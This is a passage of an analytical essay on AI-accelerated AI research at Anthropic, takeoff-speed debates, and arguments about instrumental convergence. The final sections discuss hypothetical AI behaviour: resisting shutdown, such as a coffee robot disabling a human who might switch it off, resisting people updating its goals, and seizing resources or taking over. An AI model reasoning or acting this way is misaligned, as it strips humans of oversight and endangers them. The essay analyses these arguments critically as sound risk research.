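The most serious problem is that outsiders cannot check most of the argument. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. As a condition of METR's access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing material. It admits that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how the evidence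 fits together.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable worry, especially for anyone who fears a fast takeoff. But Anthropic was also preparing that month to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what investors and competitors could read. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

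### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can speed up for many reasons, such as buying more chips, hiring better people or stumbling on a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large role when progress first picked up in late 2025.

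It isn't obvious what 80 percent of an acceleration means. Suppose the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 1.9, and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the extra 0.9. Without AI the rate would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is a large effect but noticeably less than a doubling.

Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the 80 percent, among other things, so this is the weakest of the headline findings for outsiders. The compute finding narrows the possibilities, but it cannot distinguish AI's help from other causes, such as a new training method that people would have found anyway.

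Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mostly as an assistant and seldom by contributing independently, though there were some signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. So the acceleration has come mostly from people working with AI, which counts as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense but not in Clark and Favaro's narrow one.

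The staff's own estimates of their productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls, people who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a model called Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

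Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic meets it if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its share sale, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. Anthropic has some room to disagree, because the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared the past year with a period that may have been slow.

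### From a doubled rate to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works out how much more in three steps, each with its own assumptions.

Cotra treats AI ability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. METR found that compute had not been growing any faster, so software must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose software and compute used to add one unit of progress each per year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while compute still adds one, software must add three, which is triple its earlier rate. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, its rate would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra considers 2.5- to 3-fold a reasonable range but widens it to between 2 and 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

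Researchers need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important and that each can partly replace the other (a Cobb–Douglas relationship). Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. That gives an uplift of between 4 and 9.

This step is the most sensitive to its assumptions. The table shows how the required uplift changes with the weight of labour if the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed.

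| Weight of labour in research | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| one-third | 8 | 27 |
| one-half | 4 | 9 |
| two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Ho and Whitfill's guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending corresponds to the first row. If labour and compute were harder to substitute for each other than Cotra assumes, the required uplift could be infinite. For instance, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research output. So if AI assistance has tripled Anthropic's software progress, the supply of chips for experiments cannot be limiting research that much, unless the company also increased that supply unusually fast.

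**Faster research uses up ideas faster, so the remaining problems get harder sooner.** Growth in staff and chips used to make up for the rising difficulty, but the human staff still grows at only about the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed.

For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, which gives software returns of 0.83, and efficiency previously tripled every year, then doubling the pace of software progress initially takes a labour uplift of 4. Keeping it doubled takes an uplift of about 8 after six months and about 15 after a year. Cotra allows for several months of this effect and estimates an uplift of roughly 10, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

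Much of the uncertainty comes from METR's estimate itself. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of either 1.3 or 3. With only the first two steps and equal weights throughout, an acceleration of 1.3 requires a labour uplift of about 2.6, while an acceleration of 3 requires 25.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside, and can think, read, write and talk ten times as fast. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people don't do ten times as much useful work as one. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an uplift of 4 in a similar way. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for every technical employee being able to do four hours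 of work in each hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12. The match would be worth taking seriously if the polls were reliable, but METR gives them hardly any weight, and people in other surveys have claimed much larger gains in speed than in value. Kwa's argument from code gives only a lower limit of about 2. The safest conclusion is that the labour uplift at Anthropic is probably well above the overall acceleration, and that nobody outside the company can say whether it is closer to 4 or to 15.

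### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Cotra expects the gains to compound by default, with better AI speeding up researchers more and more. But a year of faster progress does not prove that this will happen. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone is enough to keep progress accelerating when people stop adding staff and chips. Anthropic is still adding both. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing, and progress might have slowed without that growth.

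A single jump in labour uplift could also produce a year like the one METR measured. Using the same values as before, with efficiency tripling every year, suppose that AI makes researchers ten times as fast overnight but never improves again. Software progress then averages about 2.1 times its old rate over the first year, 1.4 times over the second and 1.2 times over the third, because the problems get harder while the uplift stays the same. An observer at the end of the first year would see that AI had doubled the rate of progress, even though progress was already slowing.

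Unlike in this example, Anthropic's models are still getting better. Whether that continues depends on whether each improvement adds enough to research to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues express this by splitting the growth exponent into two parts, the direct effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones and the effect of the more capable AI that those discoveries make possible. If the direct effect is 0.4, the effect through AI must be more than 0.6 for the growth rate to rise.

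A September 2026 analysis of public data estimates that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent, which doubles productivity about every five points. Since coding agents appeared, the increase has been about 9 percent per point, which doubles it about every eight. The analysis concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, but that it had been getting stronger and might reach the threshold in the near future. It describes the calculation as rough, and the calculation relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI raises their productivity.

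Later that month, the technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He credits the model behind his chart of the loop's strength to Cunningham and colleagues, whose own numbers imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Since one model can produce such different answers, they clearly depend mostly on the inputs. Naam agrees that better data are needed. He also says that he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

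Both estimates came out before METR's report. The report most weakens Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, because there now are some at Anthropic. It does not refute his other main argument, that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, because METR's measurement also comes from benchmarks.

It changes the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues less than one might expect. Suppose that labour uplift rose from none to Cotra's tenfold while a company's index rose by 30 points, as in Thomas's hypothetical year. Uplift would then have grown by about 8 percent per point, which is still below the threshold. At 15 percent per point, it would have reached 66-fold. Uplift can therefore be very large even if the loop cannot sustain itself.

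An average can hide a recent change, though, and the latest models matter more for what happens next. If staff polled on Slack were right that uplift doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and those models were less than five points apart, the recent return would be above 15 percent, but a Slack poll is weak evidence for a figure that high.

METR looked for obstacles that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, including limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of significant ones. This finding gives the most support to Cotra's expectation of compounding, but METR is not very confident in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in.

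## Would one system pull far ahead of the rest?

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from a single company, and METR's figure for all developers together was lower. If AI research keeps speeding up, the gains might stay inside one project, which would pull ahead of everyone else, or they might spread, so that many companies and countries speed up more or less together. Takeoff could be fast either way, but if one system goes wrong, a world with many others of similar ability has a better chance of stopping it.

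### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI system would pull far ahead of the rest in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's ability.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then described how Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying it. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he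 lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson's explanation is that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also says the winner of a competition tends to get far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead tends to be small if competitors buy from each other, share standards and leak information. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the rise of farming and industry had much less lopsided results. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

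Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, so one project could have everything it needed. He expected a well-designed mind to learn so efficiently that a few programmers could teach it at first, and it could learn the rest from the huge pool of data online.

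In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) added that such a loop should either peter out or explode, because anything in between would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". A reader objected that his equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, has no dividing line between fast and slow, because m can have any value. The objection seems right. In the growth models with software returns close to 1, each doubling takes only a few percent more or less time than the last, so growth can stay between the two extremes for years. Yudkowsky's better argument is that people can keep up with only a narrow part of the range of possible speeds, and an AI need not stay within it.

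They also disagreed about what the claim was. Hanson understood it to mean that in about a week, a single AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed this would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that it might take some years to reach a critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI had nanotechnology. He said a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Two to six orders of magnitude in two years means doubling every five to sixteen weeks, which is extraordinary but much less extreme than Hanson's version.

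### Christiano's argument for a "slow" takeoff

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone has an AI that could dominate the world of 2018, slightly weaker AIs will have transformed that world, and the leading system will have to compete with them. His reasons were that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, because the weaker systems can also improve themselves, only more slowly.

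"Slow" is a misleading name for the takeoff Christiano expected, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. AI Impacts notes that in Bostrom's terms a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, and a moderate one months or years. Christiano expected annual growth to take years, rather than months, to rise from 50 percent to 100 percent, and even at 50 percent the world economy would double in about 21 months. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* more accurately describes this kind of growth as "continuous, but fast".

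Christiano thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The second premise fails for them, because a chain reaction that almost sustains itself does almost no damage. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may have a similar threshold, because chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA and have almost no technology, though he says the comparison only "lightly suggests" it. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science. AI companies select their systems for usefulness, so a system just short of the threshold should already be very useful.

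Go raises a similar problem, since programs went from below the best humans to far above them in a few years. In a later discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky debated how much to infer from this. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and that so much progress was possible because people had invested so little in improving Go programs. When a field gets heavy investment, someone has usually found the easy gains already. Yudkowsky doubted that investors were wise enough to make progress smooth.

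*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This favours Christiano's view, although well-funded researchers can still miss a good idea. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also supports him. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. It finds no convincing reason to expect large jumps more often in AI than in other technologies, where they are very rare, but considers the question open.

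World output may not be a good way to test any of this. Yudkowsky rejected the test because he expected the economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a different reason. If AI starts as a small part of the economy, it can grow smoothly for a long time before it much affects the total. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. World output then rises by 12 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second and about 440 percent in the third. The first one-year doubling begins after 13 months, before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff fails Christiano's test for a slow one even though AI progress was smooth.

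### How a small lead can become a large one

Even if Christiano is right that weaker systems come first, the leader could end up far ahead. Suppose two companies follow the same growth curve, with one always four months behind. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.26 times as capable as the other company. If ability doubles every month, the same four-month lead makes it 16 times as capable.

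If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to a follower's keeps growing. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, software efficiency took a year to double at first and reached its asymptote after about 7.7 years. A company four months behind on that curve would start with about 80 percent of the leader's efficiency. It would have less than a quarter a year before the leader's asymptote, and 1/32 four months before it. If the time per trip round the loop has a minimum, the ratio eventually stops growing, but it could already be large by then.

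Hanson would reply that information leaks. If the second company can copy the leader's discoveries, it doesn't have to make them all itself. This keeps it competitive as long as copying is fast compared with progress. A rival that needs six months to learn about a new training method and make it work will keep up if the leader takes two years to replace that method, but not if the leader takes six weeks. Rivals could also use AI to copy faster, though how much faster depends partly on secrecy, which the growth equations don't include.

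A system could also have a big advantage in software efficiency without being able to take over the world. Hanson measured capacity by something like total economic product, and pointed out that an AI would need more capacity than billions of people combined to take over. A leader with 32 times its rival's efficiency might still depend on that rival, and on everyone else, for chips, electricity and customers.

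### What the field looks like in 2026

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. So any closed developer ahead of the open models was less than four months behind the leader, at least on the tests used. Hanson expected this sort of field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report using AI in much of their research and engineering, so the feedback loop isn't confined to one company.

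But a comparison of released models can miss a company's lead if its best models are unreleased. When METR published its report in November, the oldest of the three unreleased Anthropic models it had examined could have been finished about four months earlier, and four months is also the estimated lag of open models. Other developers have unreleased models too, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was four months further ahead than it appeared.

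METR's estimates of acceleration don't measure Anthropic's lead, either. If Anthropic and the rest of the industry had been progressing at the same rate, and then sped up by factors of 1.9 and 1.4 respectively, Anthropic's yearly gain on the others would equal six months of progress at the old rate. After two years it would be ahead by a year of progress at the old rate, which the others would take about eight and a half months to make at their new rate. But if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, much of its acceleration could have been catching up.

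The debate of 2008 looks fairly even in hindsight. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project to give a computer common knowledge as a long list of statements. Yudkowsky dismissed it and said that intelligence was about being able to learn. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of text, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score their predictions, observes that compute turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's models implied. A small team with deep insights and a few computers cannot train a leading model.

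The Transformer supports both views. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it and one other big idea account for most of the efficiency gains they could explain, which is the pattern Yudkowsky expected. But Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and their competitors were soon building on it. It is much less clear that the next idea of that size will spread as easily, because AI companies now have a great deal to gain from secrecy.

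Christiano's claim that weaker versions come first has held up so far. AI was speeding up research as an assistant before it could make the most important contributions alone. The economic part of his prediction is still untested, since world output is growing by only a few percent a year. The record doesn't refute Yudkowsky's threshold either, because people still do an essential part of AI research, and he expected the break to come when they no longer had to.

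### Would a leader keep its best system to itself?

UberTool planned to sell almost nothing until it was ready to take over. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) asked 25 researchers whether AI companies would do something similar. They were interviewed in August and September 2025, more than a year before METR's November report. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models in-house if they could do AI research, four expected companies to release them publicly, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, 17 of the 25, for those who expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

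The most common reason for secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing the model would help competitors. In another ten, interviewees cited the shortage of chips, because a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and do research at the same time. One former laboratory researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Some interviewees also worried about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

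The main reason for releasing models was money. A startup founder pointed out that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that investors want to see growing revenue. A researcher at a leading laboratory argued that companies would do better by trading with the rest of the world, because they know so little about fields other than AI. Hanson makes a very similar argument. A company could also keep its strongest model for research and sell a weaker one. That would be worrying, because outsiders could see the products steadily improve while the gap between them and the strongest model widened.

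Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Company researchers may know more, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in making bold claims.

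The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than as a poll. METR's findings may also have changed some minds since then.

### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues is a more recent statement of expert opinion. Its 22 authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Olson (2026) reported on it for Axios in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* on 28 September, just over five weeks before METR's report.

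The paper says that some "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These rely on METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. Suppose AI can do tasks that take an expert one working day in September 2026. At the faster pace, the time horizon would double seven times by mid-2028 and reach tasks of about 128 working days (roughly six months). At the slower pace, it would double three times and reach eight working days. METR also counts a task as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time, so a company might still need people to find out which attempts had failed.

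To see how fast progress might then become, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. At that speed, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

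This figure depends heavily on uncertain estimates. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same software returns but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. For two of the three fields, the 90 percent range for software returns includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of the other problems. They call the evidence on compute mixed, say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and find no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop.

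Their estimate of the number of AI researchers is most relevant to Hanson. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

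Twenty million AI researchers might find thousands of small insights without outside help, which is the best reason to think Engelbart's failure is a poor guide to what an AI company could do. But millions of copies of one model may have the same blind spots, and they would still have to share the company's chips for experiments. Hanson's community also included users, who discover what a tool is good for and where it fails. A company improving AI research tools could simulate many of their users, since it uses the tools itself, but simulating users in medicine or manufacturing would be harder.

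Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but they also say that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. They don't give a probability for either outcome. They judged that the gains from AI research had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but were probably approaching it. METR's report strengthens the evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't measure how far ahead the leading company is or give a new estimate of software returns, which the tenfold speed-up depends on.

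## Why might indifference be enough to destroy human interests?

A fast takeoff or a big lead would make an AI system powerful, but neither would give it a reason to hurt anyone. The usual argument for expecting harm anyway doesn't involve hatred, or even dislike. It has four steps:

1. A capable AI system has some final goal, which it pursues for its own sake.
2. Whatever the goal is, the system can almost always achieve it better with more resources, and if nobody stops it.
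3. Humans depend on the same resources, such as land and energy, and humans are the ones who might try to stop it.
4. Nothing in the goal protects humans.

If all four are true, the system takes what people need to live, and they die as a side effect. The best-known summary is from a book chapter by Yudkowsky (2008), who wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which could rearrange all the matter in the solar system without anyone being able to oppose it. A weaker system would have to buy the materials it needed.

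### Intelligence does not determine the goal

The first step in the argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system that could plan the eradication of malaria could use the same skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

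Many people feel that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people to do it is wrong. Bostrom replies that a belief about what is good may not motivate anyone without a desire to go with it, as the philosopher David Hume thought. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a system might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully. (Whether a system would understand the harm it does is a separate question.)

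The orthogonality thesis has some minor exceptions. A system with very little memory can't have very complicated goals, and one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, starting with the claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligent machine could be unkind, but not that it is likely to be. Bostrom also thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare. That was more plausible in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing the goal down. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for human welfare, although a model can learn to write about that concern without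 acting on it.

### Why different goals call for the same means

The second step is older than Bostrom's paper. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, or tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explained each drive in a sentence about chess. A machine can't play chess when it is off, so if it aims to play well, it has a reason to stay on. By the same logic, it has a reason to get more resources if they improve its chess, make copies of itself, improve its algorithms, and resist anyone who wants to change its goal. In a talk on the subject, he also said that a system has no reason in advance to care whom it hurts in getting those resources.

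Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals. He avoids the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most adults have no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

Even a system with a modest goal could keep finding uses for more resources. Bostrom imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the system and it has nothing better to do, it keeps checking. An agent that cared only about its home planet could likewise use the rest of the galaxy for defences and for computers to plan with.

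Bostrom lists conditions under which a system might not seek more resources. Getting them may not be worth the effort for a system without advanced technology, and rivals may have taken everything already. He says we don't fully understand how other powerful systems would change the reasoning. So the argument is strongest for a single superintelligence with no serious competitors, which is why it matters so much whether one project would pull far ahead.

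The third step also depends on an unstated assumption. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) points out that Bostrom openly defends two theses but leaves another implicit, roughly that the means useful for a system's goals would be harmful. But a system can also get resources through trade, and while it depends on people for chips and electricity, it has good reason to keep them alive and even happy. Bostrom accepts this but thinks relying on it would be dangerous. If a pi-calculating system ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating at once.

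### Paperclips and ants

The most famous illustration is an AI that runs a paperclip factory and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips and the machines that make them. It kills humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable atoms. Bostrom used the example in 2003 and has said he doesn't expect this particular scenario to happen.

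The problem would remain even if nobody would choose a goal as silly as making paperclips, because a system that pursued a cure for cancer just as single-mindedly could also have reason to take over every computer on Earth. The example uses paperclips only because they obviously have no value beyond a certain number. The danger also depends heavily on the goal being to make "as many as possible". A limited goal, such as filling this month's orders at a factory, needs a further argument to show that it would be dangerous, such as the argument that a system might check endlessly whether it had met the goal.

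People also compare humanity to ants on a building site. The builders have nothing against the ants, but they won't change their plans to save a nest that lies where the foundations will go.

The comparison with builders and ants illustrates indifference better than the paperclip example, because most of us have been on the builders' side, but it misleads in other ways. Builders can ignore ants because ants can't turn off a bulldozer. People could turn off an AI system, at least at first, so even a system that gave their interests no weight would have to watch them closely. As Bostrom notes, humans might be threats as well as raw material. The comparison also makes the outcome look milder than the argument predicts, because builders use a small part of the land and then stop, which leaves plenty of ants. Finally, people have some say in what AI systems want, which ants never had with builders.

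### What happens to variables the goal leaves out

Suppose a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad for them.

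For example, suppose a system divides 100 units of land between a task (T units) and a habitat (H units), so that T + H = 100. The system's score is T, so it gets the highest score, 100, by leaving nothing for the habitat. The score includes no penalty for habitat itself, but each unit left as habitat lowers the score by one point because the task can't use it.

Even with diminishing returns, converting habitat raises the score. If the score is the square root of T, the amount of land converted, the first unit adds 1 and the hundredth adds only about 0.05, but leaving that unit as habitat adds nothing.

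Now suppose that people need both the task and the habitat, and that the value to them is T × H.

| Land for the task | Land for the habitat | System's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Up to the halfway point, both the system and the people do better. Anyone who judged the system on that period would conclude that it was working well, but it would still be pursuing the same goal when it cleared the last of the habitat.

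Russell's word "often" is important because the system won't always clear the whole habitat. If the task can use only 60 units, the system has no reason to clear the other 40. If the task needs insects from the habitat, the system will keep habitat wherever the insects help the task more than clearing the land would. If people add a rule that at least 30 units must stay wild, the system will leave exactly 30, and a river that the rule doesn't mention may still run dry.

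In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with limited resources and an AI whose goal includes only some of what people value. They worked out the exact conditions under which optimising any such goal indefinitely makes the overall value to people arbitrarily low. They also found that it helps to let the goal refer to the whole state of the world, or to let people update the goal as the AI pursues it.

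The second remedy is much easier because nobody has to think of everything beforehand. But by Omohundro's argument, a system trying to maximize T has a reason to resist this remedy, since T will end up lower if people change the goal.

### Do such drives have to be built in?

In 2019 several leading AI researchers argued about this in public. The debate began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article in which the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argued that humans have that drive because they evolved as competitive primates, but AI systems did not evolve, so they will have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one.

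*The Selfish Machine*, a paper about natural selection and AI, discusses this argument. AI systems go through a kind of selection because companies copy the models that do well and drop the others, though this mostly favours models that customers like.

Russell answered on Facebook, in a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even if it has no survival instinct. If there's a 1 percent chance the human will interfere, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99 to 100 percent.

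Zador asked why this should be the best policy in reality, where killing people is risky because other people would retaliate, perhaps with robots built to protect them. If pressing the button brings a 5 percent chance of being destroyed, the robot's chance of success falls to 95 percent, so it should leave the human alone. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

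I don't think either calculation is wrong. Russell showed that the motive doesn't require an instinct, and Zador showed that it can be outweighed. But Zador's answer depends on people being able to retaliate, and retaliation might not threaten a superintelligence.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that people would build safeguards into the goal, along with a way to add new ones when something went wrong. Finally, he argued that any machine can be physically attacked, and that a second machine designed only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources. The first reply is right about goals that end, but the robot could still harm someone who got in its way before it delivered the coffee. The last reply holds only if the defender is roughly as capable as the attacker, and equal hardware wouldn't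 ensure that if the attacker's software were 32 times as efficient.

They disagreed most about the safeguards. LeCun thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without any. Russell's counterexample was Facebook, LeCun's own employer, which had once set software that reached billions of people to maximise clicks, and this turned out to be the wrong goal. LeCun found the same example reassuring, because Facebook noticed the bad effects and changed the goal.

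Russell has the stronger argument about stupidity, since clever people did choose a bad goal. But the correction worked because Facebook's software had no way to resist it. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, worried that mistakes would become more serious and leave less time to react as systems grew more powerful. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take that risk with human existence.

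### How many goals favour staying switched on?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, was frustrated by the exchange. In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points but that "confusion hangs thick in the air". We can't tell from one example of a goal that makes a robot dangerous, or harmless, how common such goals are.

Turner and colleagues tried to answer that question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal assigns each of the four outcomes a random value, being switched off is best only a quarter of the time, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of goals. If staying on gives access to 99 outcomes, it is optimal for 99 percent of goals. The theorems extend this to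 a wide class of environments and define "power" as, roughly, the ability to achieve many different goals.

This is a real result, but it is far from a prediction of disaster. It concerns optimal behaviour, which no actual system achieves. It treats goals as though they were chosen at random, whereas developers train systems towards particular behaviour, which can include accepting shutdown. A system can also keep its own options open without taking options away from people. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

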